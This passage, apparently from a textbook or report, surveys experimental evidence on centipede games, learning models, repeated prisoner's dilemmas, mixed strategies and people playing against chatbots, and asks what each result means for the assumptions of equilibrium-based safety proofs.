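A calculation for the four-move game shows how mistakes at the end affect play at the beginning. With a precision of λ = 2 for payoffs in dollars, Blue passes by mistake at move 4 only 4 per cent of the time. But Red would win $6.40 if Blue did, so Red expects to lose less by passing at move 3 and does so 24 per cent of the time. This is above the one-in-seven threshold, so passing becomes the better choice for Blue at move 2, and Blue passes 62 per cent of the time. Red then passes at move 1 76 per cent of the time.

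These figures correctly show people taking more often as the game went on, but they understate passing at the first and last moves. In the experiment, 93 per cent of Reds passed at move 1, and 25 per cent of the Blues who reached move 4 passed there. Halving the precision raises the predicted passing rate at move 4 to 17 per cent, but lowers it at move 1 to 70 per cent. Some of the Blues who passed at move 4 may have done so deliberately.

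Mistakes are a more convincing explanation in the constant-sum game. With the payoffs above, Red gains by passing if Blue has more than a 36 per cent chance of passing next. When a later group of players in Bilbao chose their moves in this game, 36 per cent of Blues passed at their first chance. Red therefore lost almost nothing on average by passing once, and QRE predicts that mistakes with such small losses will be common.

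### Limited reasoning

Level-k players can pass without making mistakes or caring about anyone else. Suppose a level-0 player takes or passes with equal probability at every move. The higher levels then play the four-move game like this:

| Level | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always passes | Takes at move 4 |
| 2 | Takes at move 3 | Takes at move 4 |
| 3 | Takes at move 3 | Takes at move 2 |
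| 4 | Takes at move 1 | Takes at move 2 |

In the four-move game, Red takes on the first move only if Red reasons at level 4 or above, and the guessing games in an earlier section suggest that few people reason that far. In the six-move game, Red would have to reason at level 6. This fits the drop in first-move taking from 7 per cent with four moves to 1 per cent with six.

Toshiji Kawagoe and Hirokazu Takizawa compared the two explanations in 2012, using their own data and those of four earlier studies. Level-k fitted play in the growing games better than a sequential version of QRE with altruists. They found no difference in fit between the two models in the constant-sum games.

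Level-k players never revise their view of an opponent, even though each move in a sequential game gives them new information. In *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, Lin and Palfrey (2024) let players learn from earlier moves. As in the ordinary cognitive hierarchy model, each player believes that the others are at lower levels. If the average level is 1.25, a level-2 Blue initially thinks Red has a 44 per cent chance of being at level 0. A level-0 Red passes at move 1 only half the time, but a level-1 Red always does, so after seeing a pass, Blue lowers the estimated chance that Red is at level 0 to 29 per cent.

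The model also predicts that play will depend on how the experimenter asks for choices. If level-0 players decide move by move, they take at their first turn half the time. If they pick one of four plans in advance (take at the first, second or third turn, or never), they take at the first turn only a quarter of the time. Higher-level players expect this and wait longer too.

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, tested this prediction with 192 people in California. Each person played six different six-move games both by deciding move by move and by picking a plan. Games ended on average at move 3.86 with move-by-move decisions and at move 4.00 with plans. In a third treatment, people chose in advance but made a separate decision for each of their turns. This left level-0 behaviour unchanged, and the average was again 3.86.

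The effect is small, and the model did not correctly predict which games would show it most. A version that added noisy choice fitted the data better and accounted for the differences between games. This matters for verification because the three treatments are equivalent in standard game theory, so a model of a system may not distinguish choosing a stopping point in advance from deciding step by step, even though people behave differently in the two cases.

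### Sixteen games that separate the explanations

In the usual growing game, all three explanations predict a lot of passing, so a good fit there is weak evidence for any of them. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) uses 16 six-move games designed to make the explanations' predictions differ as often as possible. In Bilbao, 151 people played each game once, without feedback, by choosing in advance where to stop. The table shows, for three of the games, how often they chose to take at their first chance.

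| What happens to the total as players pass | Red takes at first chance | Blue takes at first chance |
|---|---|---|
| It grows (McKelvey and Palfrey's game) | 4% | 19% |
| It stays the same (Fey and colleagues' game) | 22% | 64% |
| It shrinks | 64% | 71% |

The same people played all three games, and the equilibrium in each was to take immediately. They did so mostly in games where passing offered them little, so an inability to reason backward doesn't fully explain why people passed in the growing game.

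Iriberri and colleagues then estimated which explanation best described each person across all 16 games. Equilibrium best described about 10 per cent of people, level-k about 60 per cent and QRE just under 30 per cent. Another 3 per cent were optimists, who aimed for the highest payoff they could see. Strong altruism and strong dislike of inequality together accounted for no more than 5 per cent. Weaker forms of these motives fitted 14 per cent, but those people behaved almost exactly like selfish equilibrium players.

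They also tested whether some players look only two or three moves ahead. Such players behave much like level-1 and level-2 players, and the data did not support adding them as a separate group. McKelvey and Palfrey's idea that selfish players imitate altruists, which they tested too, fitted about a tenth of people, but these people would have had to believe that 68 per cent of the others were altruists.

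The 60 per cent figure for level-k needs some caution, because level 1 described the people assigned to it better than the alternatives did, but not closely. In one version of the estimates, these people chose at random about 60 per cent of the time, so they made the predicted choice only about 55 per cent of the time.

The evidence against altruism is also more mixed than these estimates suggest. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Healy asked players how much they valued each outcome and what they expected others to do, and found support for social motives. Iriberri and colleagues reply that Healy used only growing games, where altruism has the most influence.

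Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, also asked about beliefs, but compared a game whose total payoff grows with a constant-sum one. Both games had three moves and the same thresholds for passing. For example, the first player should pass if the second has more than a one-in-three chance of passing. If people cared only about their own money, they should have followed their beliefs equally well in both games.

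The 120 students in Pittsburgh chose the best response to their stated beliefs less often in the growing game. This is some evidence that a larger total attracts people for its own sake. Wang also found that second players who had seen a pass seldom remained certain that the first player was rational and expected the second player to be rational too. The pass had weakened the belief that backward induction relies on, as Reny's argument predicts.

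### The dispute over chess players

If people pass because they can't reason backward, experts at thinking ahead should take at once. Palacios-Huerta and Volij tested this in *Field centipedes* (2009) with highly ranked chess players, using a six-move game that started with $4 for one player and $1 for the other. Of the chess players who moved first, 69 per cent took at once, including every Grandmaster, the highest rank in chess. In games between students, the figure was 3 per cent, according to Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013).

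Palacios-Huerta and Volij then paired chess players with students in a laboratory. Chess players ended the game on the first move less often against students than against each other, and students played closer to equilibrium against chess players than against other students. They concluded that play depends on a player's own rationality and their assessment of the opponent's, not on altruism.

In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the chess experiment at two American tournaments and got nearly the opposite result. Only 3.9 per cent of first movers took the money at once, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did. First movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have taken.

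The same players also played two races to 100, which test backward reasoning without social motives. Two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because the opponent can then reach only 91 to 99, which leaves 100 within reach on the next turn. The same reasoning applies to every multiple of 10 from 80 down to 10, so the second player can always win.

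In the other race, players could add up to 10. The winning totals are then 89, 78, 67 and so on down to 1, so the first player can always win. The loser gets nothing in either race, so the players cannot gain jointly by cooperating. The winning strategy also works whatever the opponent does.

Even experts' backward reasoning was sensitive to a small change in the rules. In the race with numbers up to 9, one player found the winning strategy by the first winning total in 57 per cent of games. This happened in only 13 per cent of games with numbers up to 10, probably because the winning totals form a less obvious pattern.

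Levitt and colleagues found no systematic link between skill in the races and taking early in the centipede game. Fifteen people made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. If they had been as likely to take as Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players, the chance of all ten passing would have been less than 1 in 100,000.

This result is strong evidence that people who can reason backward sometimes still pass. It is weaker evidence about how well people predict others, because a player in the race needs to know only the winning totals. In the centipede game, the same player also has to judge whether the opponent will reason backward.

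Players' different expectations of their opponents could explain why the two chess experiments had different results. The payoffs have the same proportions as in the four-move game, so a selfish player should take at once only if they think the opponent is at least 86 per cent likely to take next. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew that their opponents were chess players and may have been that confident. Levitt and colleagues' players did not know who their opponents were, though they probably assumed their opponents were chess players.

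Those players may also have expected each other to cooperate. Levitt and colleagues report that tournament players sometimes agree in advance to draw or share prize money. One Grandmaster who passed all the way to the end explained, "I can trust him. I will continue."

Playing several games with the same partner is a less likely cause of the difference. Players did not know in advance that they would meet again, and those who played the centipede game first ended it at the first move in only 1.9 per cent of games. Researchers could test whether expectations explain the difference by asking chess players at several tournaments, before they move, what they expect their opponents to do.

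### Giving up money on the last move

The player who moves last doesn't need to predict anyone, so their choice is better evidence of what people want than earlier choices are. In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, 19 chess players reached the sixth and last move, where they could take $128 or pass and receive $64. Seven of them passed. They may have been rewarding an opponent who had passed to them. A mistake seems less likely, because passing cost them $64.

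The clearest evidence that people pursue more than money comes from ultimatum bargaining, the game from the first section in which one player proposes a split and a stranger, the responder, can reject it and leave both with nothing. Backward induction predicts that the responder will accept any positive amount, so the proposer will offer very little. In experiments, responders often reject small offers. A responder who rejects $1 out of $10 faces no uncertainty about later moves and has chosen to lose a dollar rather than accept the division.

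Generous offers are harder to interpret, because a selfish proposer will also offer more if they expect low offers to be rejected. Limited reasoning also matters in longer negotiations. In a 2002 study of three-round bargaining, Eric Johnson and colleagues concluded that both limited reasoning and social motives contributed to the departures from equilibrium.

### What a proof can assume about sequential choices

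Suppose two operators take turns deciding whether to shut down a machine that becomes more dangerous the longer it runs, and their payoffs are those in the four-move table. A verification tool using either Nash or subgame-perfect equilibrium would report that the first operator always shuts the machine down immediately. In the 1992 experiment, the first player chose to continue in 93 per cent of the games with those payoffs.

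Assumption 3, common knowledge of rationality, is the hardest to defend here. Even if both operators were rational and selfish, the proof would fail if each thought the other had a one-in-five chance of continuing. Training them to reason backward might not help, since the best players in the races passed too. The engineer would also have to give each operator good reason to expect the other to stop.

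Whether **Assumption 4** holds, that people choose optimally after every history, depends on how far away the end is. In the race with numbers up to 10, chess players who could still move to a winning total of 23, 34, 45, 56 or 67 did so less than 5 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 20 per cent at 78 and 75 per cent at 89. Social motives can't explain these failures. The results give some support to a proof that relies on people seeing one or two steps ahead, at least for experts with time to think, but very little to one that relies on ten steps.

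**Assumption 5**, that the model contains people's real goals, can fail because people sometimes give up money to help or punish another player. Even rare motives can matter, since the equilibrium prediction for move 1 reverses if players know that 5 per cent of them are altruists. Before relying on a proof about a sequential system, the engineer should therefore check whether the result still holds if a small share of people have different goals.

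## Repeated play: when experience brings people to equilibrium

Much of the evidence so far comes from people with little or no experience of the game. Many economists therefore defend equilibrium as a prediction about experienced players. John Nash gave a version of this defence in his 1950 thesis, arguing that people don't need to understand the whole game if they play it often and keep track of how well each choice does. They then get the correct beliefs of assumption 2 from experience, and don't need common knowledge of rationality (assumption 3).

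Part of this argument is easy to prove. Suppose people expect others to keep choosing as they have in the past, and best-respond to that expectation. If everyone's choices settle down, those choices eventually make up almost all of past play. Each person is then best-responding to what the others actually do, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. But this proof assumes that play settles, and it doesn't show how long that will take or which equilibrium people will reach.

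In some games, play may never settle, even as people learn. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who sees a lot of rock switches to paper, which makes scissors attractive, and then rock again. In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) used two versions of this game with a fourth option called Dumb. Each has a single equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time. Learning theory predicts that play will approach equilibrium in the stable version but cycle among rock, paper and scissors in the unstable one, especially at high stakes. People playing the unstable version at high stakes chose Dumb less often and stayed further from equilibrium than the other groups, but they still chose Dumb much more often than learning theory predicts.

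### Three models of learning

To predict where play will go, researchers need a rule for how the result of one round changes the next choice. The entry game from the first section shows how three such rules differ. An entrant that stays out earns 2. One that enters earns 3 if the incumbent acquiesces and 0 if the incumbent fights. Suppose two of the first five incumbents fought and three acquiesced. In the sixth round, the entrant stays out and earns 2, then learns that the incumbent had chosen to acquiesce, so entering would have earned 3.

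**Reinforcement learning** means repeating what has worked. In the basic model in *Predicting How People Play Games* (Erev and Roth, 1998), each option has a running total, which grows by the payoff received whenever the player chooses that option. The probability of choosing an option is its total divided by the sum of all the totals. If the totals before the sixth round are 10 for staying out and 9 for entering, the entrant stays out with probability 10/19, or 53 per cent. Staying out in that round earns 2, which raises the probability to 12/21, or 57 per cent. The 3 that entering would have earned has no effect. Someone who learns this way doesn't need to know the payoff table, or even that there is an opponent.

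**Fictitious play** is the oldest model of belief learning. The player expects opponents to choose each option as often as they have so far, and plays the best response. Before the sixth round, the entrant puts the chance of a fight at 2/5, so entering has an expected payoff of 1.8, compared with 2 for staying out. After that round, the estimate falls to 2/6 and both options have an expected payoff of 2. One more acquiescence would make entering better. The sixth round therefore moves a belief learner towards entering, although it made a reinforcement learner more likely to stay out.

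**Experience-weighted attraction** (EWA) combines the two. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, give each option a rating, its attraction *A*, which changes after every round:

*A*(new) = [φ · *N*(old) · *A*(old) + *w* · payoff] / *N*(new), where *N*(new) = ρ · *N*(old) + 1

The payoff is what the option earned or would have earned. The weight *w* is 1 for the option the player chose and δ for the others. *N* measures how much past experience counts, φ sets how fast old payoffs fade, and ρ determines whether attractions are sums or averages of payoffs. A logit formula, like the one for quantal response, turns attractions into choice probabilities.

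For the entrant, let φ and ρ both be 1, so that past experience keeps its full weight and attractions are averages. *N* rises from 5 to 6. The attraction of staying out remains 2, because (5 × 2 + 2)/6 = 2. The attraction of entering changes from 1.8 to (5 × 1.8 + 3δ)/6.

| δ | Kind of learner | New attraction of entering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reinforcement learner, averaging payoffs | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | In between | 1.75 |
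| 1 | Belief learner (fictitious play) | 2.00 |

Camerer and Ho's estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so people weighted money they had missed about half as much as money they had earned. Their estimates of φ ranged from about 0.8 to 1.

### How well the learning models predict

Erev and Roth collected all the experiments they could find in which people had played a game at least 100 times and the only equilibrium required players to randomise. Even a reinforcement model with one parameter predicted play better than equilibrium did. Erev and Roth improved the model's predictions by adding the assumptions that people forget old payoffs and experiment.

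Camerer and Ho estimated EWA on part of their data and predicted the rest. They generally rejected pure reinforcement and pure belief learning in favour of EWA, which combines the two, although belief learning did better in some constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. One objection is that a model with so many parameters can fit almost anything. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong replaced most of the parameters with functions of the player's experience, leaving one to estimate. Across seven games, this version predicted play in new games as well as the original did.

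A second objection is that the published games could not show how accurate equilibrium is on average, because it had predicted play much worse in some experimenters' games than in others'. *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* (Erev, Roth and colleagues, 2007) therefore used 40 two-by-two constant-sum games that a computer drew at random. Each pair of people played one game 500 times, and each win paid 4 cents. The models' parameters were fitted to 30 of the games, and their predictions were tested on the other ten.

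Erev and colleagues asked how many other pairs an experimenter would have to watch to predict a new pair's choices as accurately as each model did.

| Model | First 100 rounds | Last 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.7 pairs | 1.4 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | 37 pairs | 13 pairs |
| Fictitious play with noise | 10 pairs | 16 pairs |
| EWA | 7 pairs | 15 pairs |

Even after 400 rounds, watching two pairs of players gave a better forecast than calculating the equilibrium. Judging from the published errors, the equilibrium prediction was typically about 21 percentage points away from average behaviour in the first 100 rounds and 17 in the last 100, so people had moved only a little towards equilibrium. When learning models were fitted to 30 games, experience-weighted attraction (EWA) fitted best, but it predicted the other ten games slightly less well than simpler models. All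 the learning models were much closer to one another than to equilibrium, so an engineer gains more from replacing equilibrium with any of them than from choosing the best one.

The models' success doesn't show that people think this way. *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets* describes an experiment in which people played a constant-sum game 60 times and stated their beliefs in every round. In 2002, Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter analysed data of this kind and found that the stated beliefs differed greatly from the beliefs fictitious play assumes. A model based on the stated beliefs predicted choices better than reinforcement learning or EWA.

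### Guessing games converge and centipede games mostly don't

In Nagel's beauty contests with *p* below 1, guesses fell towards zero from round to round, but Nagel found no sign that people were reasoning more steps ahead. Guesses can fall without deeper reasoning. With *p* = 2/3, if everyone guesses two thirds of the previous average, an average that starts at 36.7 falls to 24.5, 16.3 and 10.9 in the next three rounds, and below 1 after nine. Guesses also moved towards equilibrium in Ho, Camerer and Weigelt's 1998 experiments, and they moved faster among people who had already played a different version of the contest.

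The rules of a beauty contest make this kind of learning easy. Everyone sees the target after each round, so anyone who guessed too high knows to guess lower. The best reply to the last round is also always closer to equilibrium than play in that round was.

In centipede games, where the equilibrium is to take the money at once, the evidence is less clear. McKelvey and Palfrey found that their later games ended earlier, and read this as a sign of learning. Nagel and Tang (1998), in *Experimental Results on the Centipede Game in Normal Form*, object that this trend appears when all the sessions are pooled, but that the separate sessions show no clear movement. Cox and James (2015), in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, give McKelvey and Palfrey some support. They repeated the original design and found that play moved towards immediate taking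 somewhat faster than in 1992. It moved faster still when the player who didn't take got nothing, or when the stakes were higher.

Ten rounds may be too few to show where play is heading. Nagel and Tang's participants, sixty students in Bonn, played 100. They chose in advance where to stop in a 12-move game, against opponents drawn at random from a group of six. First players chose to take at the first move 0.5 per cent of the time. The average stopping point moved slightly earlier in one of the five sessions, but no session showed a clear movement towards equilibrium.

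Play stayed in place because two adjustments offset each other. Players who changed their choice mostly waited longer after taking the money first, and took earlier after the opponent had beaten them to it. The most common choice among first players was to take at move 9. When they had done so and the opponent hadn't taken earlier, 62 per cent chose move 9 again, 29 per cent waited longer next time and 9 per cent took earlier. When the opponent had taken first, 38 per cent took earlier next time and 13 per cent waited longer.

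A player who took first also never saw how long the opponent would have waited, so they couldn't tell whether they had stopped too soon. With only six possible opponents, some players may have kept passing to encourage the others to do the same. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about large groups of strangers.

Nagel and Tang scored several models against these choices on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (always wrong). Equilibrium scored 1.99, random choice 0.86 and the reinforcement models between 0.56 and 0.60. Fictitious play scored 1.32 because it predicts steady movement towards immediate taking. Always passing is never a best response for the last mover, so it dies out, and then the next-latest choice dies out too. However, the test put fictitious play at a disadvantage, because the model had to predict a single choice with certainty and used information about the opponents that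 the players didn't have.

Whether play converges to equilibrium may depend on how much players lose by making a mistake. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, compared three games with similar subgame-perfect equilibria and found that play approached equilibrium in two of them but not in the third, ultimatum bargaining. If a proposer offers $1 out of $10, rejecting it costs the responder $1 but costs the proposer $9. If players learn by reinforcement, proposers therefore stop making low offers before responders learn to accept them. A safety proof that assumes equilibrium play could fail for the same reason if a user's mistake does the user little harm but endangers someone else.

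### Cooperation with a known last round

When two people play a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, backward induction from the last round predicts that both will defect ("confess" in Brice's version) in every round, although both would do better if they both cooperated.

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people learn this. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found that defection began earlier as people gained experience, while James Andreoni and John Miller found that it began later. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one to find out why the results differed. Students in New York played 20 or 30 matches, each lasting four or eight rounds with the same partner. In every round, each player earned 51 points if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. In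 the easy game, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 63 and the cooperator earned 22. In the difficult game, they earned 87 and 5.

To measure how risky cooperation is, Embrey and colleagues compare two simple plans: always defect, or cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good. The second column of the table shows how likely the partner must be to follow the cooperative plan for that plan to earn as much, on average, as always defecting.

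| Game | Chance of a cooperative partner needed | Round 1 cooperation, matches 1–15 | Round 1 cooperation, matches 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The two middle games differ in length, but cooperating in them requires the same confidence in the partner, and their first-round cooperation rates did not differ significantly. This is evidence against the common view that people cooperate in longer games because they can't reason back through many rounds. A longer game also makes successful cooperation worth more, while the risk is still only one bad round.

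In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation rose while last-round cooperation nearly vanished, because people were learning two things at once. At first, many switched between cooperating and defecting. With experience, most came to use a threshold strategy, cooperating until a chosen round and defecting from then on, or sooner if the partner defected. This removed many early defections. But the best response to a partner who will defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6, so people gradually moved their thresholds earlier. After a cooperative start, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier for every ten matches. An experimenter could therefore see cooperation rise or fall, depending on how far each process had gone.

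To predict how cooperation would change with more play, Embrey and colleagues fitted a belief-learning model to each person and simulated 1,000 matches. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation was still declining at the end but had not disappeared. In the other three games, it quickly fell below 10 per cent. When they gave the simulated players from the easy eight-round game the difficult payoffs, cooperation also fell below 10 per cent, in fewer than 50 matches. The difference in speed is therefore better explained by the payoffs than by differences between the players. In the easy game, players could earn nearly the same amount with several different thresholds, so they had little reason to change.

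These results partly support the claim that experience brings people to equilibrium, since behaviour near the end of a match moved in the predicted direction in every game. But a proof that relies on players defecting from the first round could still be wrong about people who have played a thousand matches.

### Cooperation with no known last round

Backward induction starts from the last round, so two players can't use it if they never know which round that is. Experimenters create this situation by giving the match a fixed probability of ending after each round. Cooperation and defection can then both be equilibria.

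Suppose mutual cooperation pays 1 per round and mutual defection 0, and defecting on a cooperator pays 1 + *g*. The match continues after each round with probability *c*, so it lasts 1/(1 − *c*) rounds on average. If the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, cooperating earns 1/(1 − *c*) on average, while defecting earns 1 + *g* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if *c* is at least *g*/(1 + *g*). For *g* = 1, this threshold is 1/2.

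*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combines data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a match. The last row covers games that pass a stricter test, which requires cooperating to be the better plan even when the partner is only 50% likely to cooperate.

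| Type of game | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation can't be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation passes the stricter test | 54% | 56% | 63% |

With experience, people moved towards equilibrium in games where defection was the only equilibrium. In games where cooperation was also an equilibrium, about half still cooperated in the first round of the fifteenth match, but the rate varied widely between games. In one, with a continuation probability of 0.875 and small gains and losses from defection, 86 per cent cooperated in the seventh match. In another, very few cooperated, because a player who cooperated alone lost eight times what mutual cooperation would have earned.

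Experience also made people respond more strongly to the chance of another round. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising that chance from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in the first match, but from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth. New users may therefore behave similarly in two systems where experienced users would behave very differently.

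Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that economists shouldn't assume people will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it. They found high cooperation only where cooperating made sense even for people who doubted their partner would cooperate. This evidence counts equally against relying on a verification tool that checks only the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff, as PRISM-games does. In a later working paper, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko say it is still unclear exactly what determines cooperation in these games.

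### Games that reward being unpredictable

In some games, such as Rosa and Carl's, equilibrium requires both players to randomise. Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment used a card game of this type. Each player has an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both show a card at the same time. The first player wins if both show jokers or if they show two different non-joker cards. Otherwise, the second player wins. In equilibrium, both show the joker 40 per cent of the time and each other card 20 per cent of the time, and the first player wins 40 per cent of rounds.

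Twenty-five pairs of students played 105 rounds each. First players showed the joker 36 per cent of the time and won about 41 per cent of rounds. Second players showed the joker 43 per cent of the time. O'Neill took these results as good support for the theory.

James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed O'Neill's data in 1990 and rejected the equilibrium prediction. Players who randomise should make each choice independently of earlier ones, but many students' choices depended on their own earlier cards or their opponent's. O'Neill replied that a theory can be slightly wrong and still be close. For a proof that depends only on how often people choose each option, the averages in this game were close enough to equilibrium to be useful. But the patterns Brown and Rosenthal found would invalidate a proof that relies on nobody being able to guess the next choice, as with guards who vary their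 patrols.

Professional athletes have years of practice at being unpredictable and play for high stakes. In equilibrium, every option a player uses should win equally often, which researchers can check from match records. Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001) did this for serves in ten major tennis matches. Servers won about equally often whether they served to the receiver's left or right, but they switched sides too often for their choices to be random. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football. Success rates were statistically equal across directions, and he found no evidence that players' choices depended on earlier kicks.

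Researchers disagree about whether this skill carries over to other games. In 2008, Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional footballers played O'Neill's card game close to equilibrium in a laboratory, while students didn't. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley then tested professional footballers, poker players and bridge players, and found that they did not play the equilibrium. Wooders reanalysed the 2008 data and found that footballers who had shown a card too often in the first half of the session tended to show it too rarely in the second, as if they were correcting their totals. By several of his measures, the students were closer to equilibrium than the professionals.

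The match records are good evidence that long practice with immediate results can bring people close to equilibrium in the situation they practised. But the laboratory results give an engineer little reason to expect the same people to do as well in a new situation.

### Rare events and emergencies

Experience can also lead people to favour the worse option. In experiments by Greg Barron and Ido Erev (2003), people chose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons and saw the result each time. In one condition, they always lost 3 points when they pressed the first button. With the second, they lost 32 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, a larger average loss of 3.2 points. Over 400 choices, people pressed the second button 60 per cent of the time.

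A taste for risk doesn't explain this, because when the same numbers were gains, people pressed the risky button only 28 per cent of the time, even though it was better on average. In both cases, they acted as if the rare result was less likely than it was. Erev reports in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that people who have only read a description of such a choice tend to make the opposite error and are at first too sensitive to rare outcomes, but that feedback then leads most of them to behave as if "it won't happen to me".

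One explanation is that people rely on a few recent results. Someone who remembers only the last five results from the risky button would have seen no loss 59 per cent of the time, close to the rate at which people chose it. The same rule predicts 41 per cent for the version with gains, well above the observed 28 per cent, so it can't fully explain people's choices. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022) describes a continuing dispute in which studies of average choice rates favour this explanation, while studies of individual decisions suggest that a sizeable minority react mainly to the most recent result.

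A warning that is usually a false alarm creates the same problem. Each time operators ignore it and nothing happens, they save some effort and have another reason to ignore it next time. An engineer who assumes experienced operators have learned to best-respond could therefore be wrong about the event the proof is meant to cover.

In the experiments, people came closest to equilibrium when they played often, could see what they should have done, and faced a game that stayed the same. An emergency usually meets none of these conditions. An operator who faces a particular emergency once a year would need 30 years to get as much experience as the students in Embrey and colleagues' experiment got in about an hour and a half.

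The operator also sees only what followed from the action they took. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in the 1990s that people can indefinitely keep false beliefs about events that their own choices prevent. Suppose incumbents decide whether to fight only after a competitor enters. An entrant that stays out because it expects a fight will never discover that the incumbents would not have fought. This weakens the case for assumption 4, that people respond optimally after every history, because they learn nothing from ordinary experience about histories that never occur. A software update may also change the game and make previously correct beliefs wrong.

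Drills can give operators some of the practice they lack, and people who had played one beauty contest learned another faster. But people's level of reasoning didn't carry over between the two families of games that Georganas and colleagues compared, and it is doubtful whether footballers' skill carried over to cards. A drill is therefore more likely to help if it closely resembles the emergency and shows people what would have happened if they had chosen differently. For an emergency that operators have never practised, the evidence on initial play is a better guide than evidence on experienced players.

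## People playing against machines

Almost all the evidence so far comes from people playing against other people. An engineer who applies it to a system with an AI player relies on assumption 6, that people behave the same way when another player is a machine. The assumption could fail because people expect a machine to behave differently, or because they care less about what it gets.

### Guessing against chatbots

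In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a beauty contest with three players, *p* = 2/3 and a prize of £3. Each student played it first against two other students and later against two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. The students learned no results until the end.

| | Against people | Against chatbots |
|---|---|---|
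| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Share who guessed zero | 4.2% | 15.3% |

Half the students guessed lower against the chatbots, by 18 points on average. Just over a third guessed higher, by 7 points on average.

The order of play makes these results harder to interpret. Every student faced people first and chatbots later, and guesses in beauty contests tend to fall with practice even when players get no feedback. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several other versions of the game before playing this one against people. In the fourth, it was their first game. If that session is excluded, the difference in average guesses falls from 6 points to 4 and is no longer statistically significant. The share guessing zero still rises, from 5.6 to 16.7 per cent, but this is also just short of significance. With only 54 students left, the tests could easily have missed a real effect.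 The experiment is therefore some evidence that a minority expect equilibrium play from chatbots, but only weak evidence that people in general guess lower against them.

Eleven students guessed zero against the chatbots. Six of them explained that the chatbots could work out the equilibrium. Four expected the chatbots to cooperate, so that everyone would choose the same number and share the prize. Players could split the prize by all choosing any one number, but only zero is an equilibrium.

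In fact, both chatbots guessed 50. They were GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which OpenAI and Anthropic replaced long ago, so their guesses are weak evidence about current models. The students who expected zero were badly wrong, but their mistake did them no harm, because any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. A guess of zero, for example, makes the average 33.3 and the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. The same overconfidence in a machine could do harm in a situation where the best response depends more on what the machine does.

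Di Cagno and Lin (2025), in *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning*, found a similar effect in a beauty contest where some players had help from an AI system. People overestimated these opponents and reasoned more steps ahead against them. An engineer may therefore have to allow for changes in what people expect of each other, even if the AI only advises them.

### When people know what the machine will do

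Barak and Costa-Gomes also gave the students a task that tests assumption 1 (best response) separately from beliefs. A computer drew the opponents' numbers at random and showed them to the student, who could use a calculator. With eight opponents, 59 of the 72 students (82 per cent) found a winning number. With two opponents, 69 students did.

The same students did much worse when they had to rely on their own predictions. In a two-player contest, only 17 of the 72 made a guess consistent with what they said the others would do. The test was strict: a guess passed only if it was no higher than the lowest number the student had predicted for any of the 17 other people in the session. A student who expected just one of them to guess lower failed, even though this reduced the chance of winning by only about 6 percentage points. Even so, the gap suggests that forming a belief and acting on it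 is much harder than responding to known behaviour.

A machine that follows a fixed rule can remove uncertainty about how an opponent will play, if people know the rule. *Cognitive ability and the effect of strategic uncertainty* (Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues) compared people who played simple two-by-two games against another person with people who played against a program whose behaviour they knew. Play differed more between the two groups among people with higher cognitive ability. Explaining a system's program to its users may therefore help some of them much more than others.

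People may also reason differently if they know only that the machine reasons well. In *Interacting with Man or Machine*, Bayer and Renou (2024) gave people a task in which they had to draw conclusions from a partner's behaviour. On simple versions people did much better with a human partner, but on difficult ones they did better with an AI. When Bayer and Renou replaced the AI with human experts, they found that the difference came from knowing that the partner reasoned correctly, not from the partner being a machine. In terms of the six assumptions, the AI changed people's beliefs about the other player's rationality.

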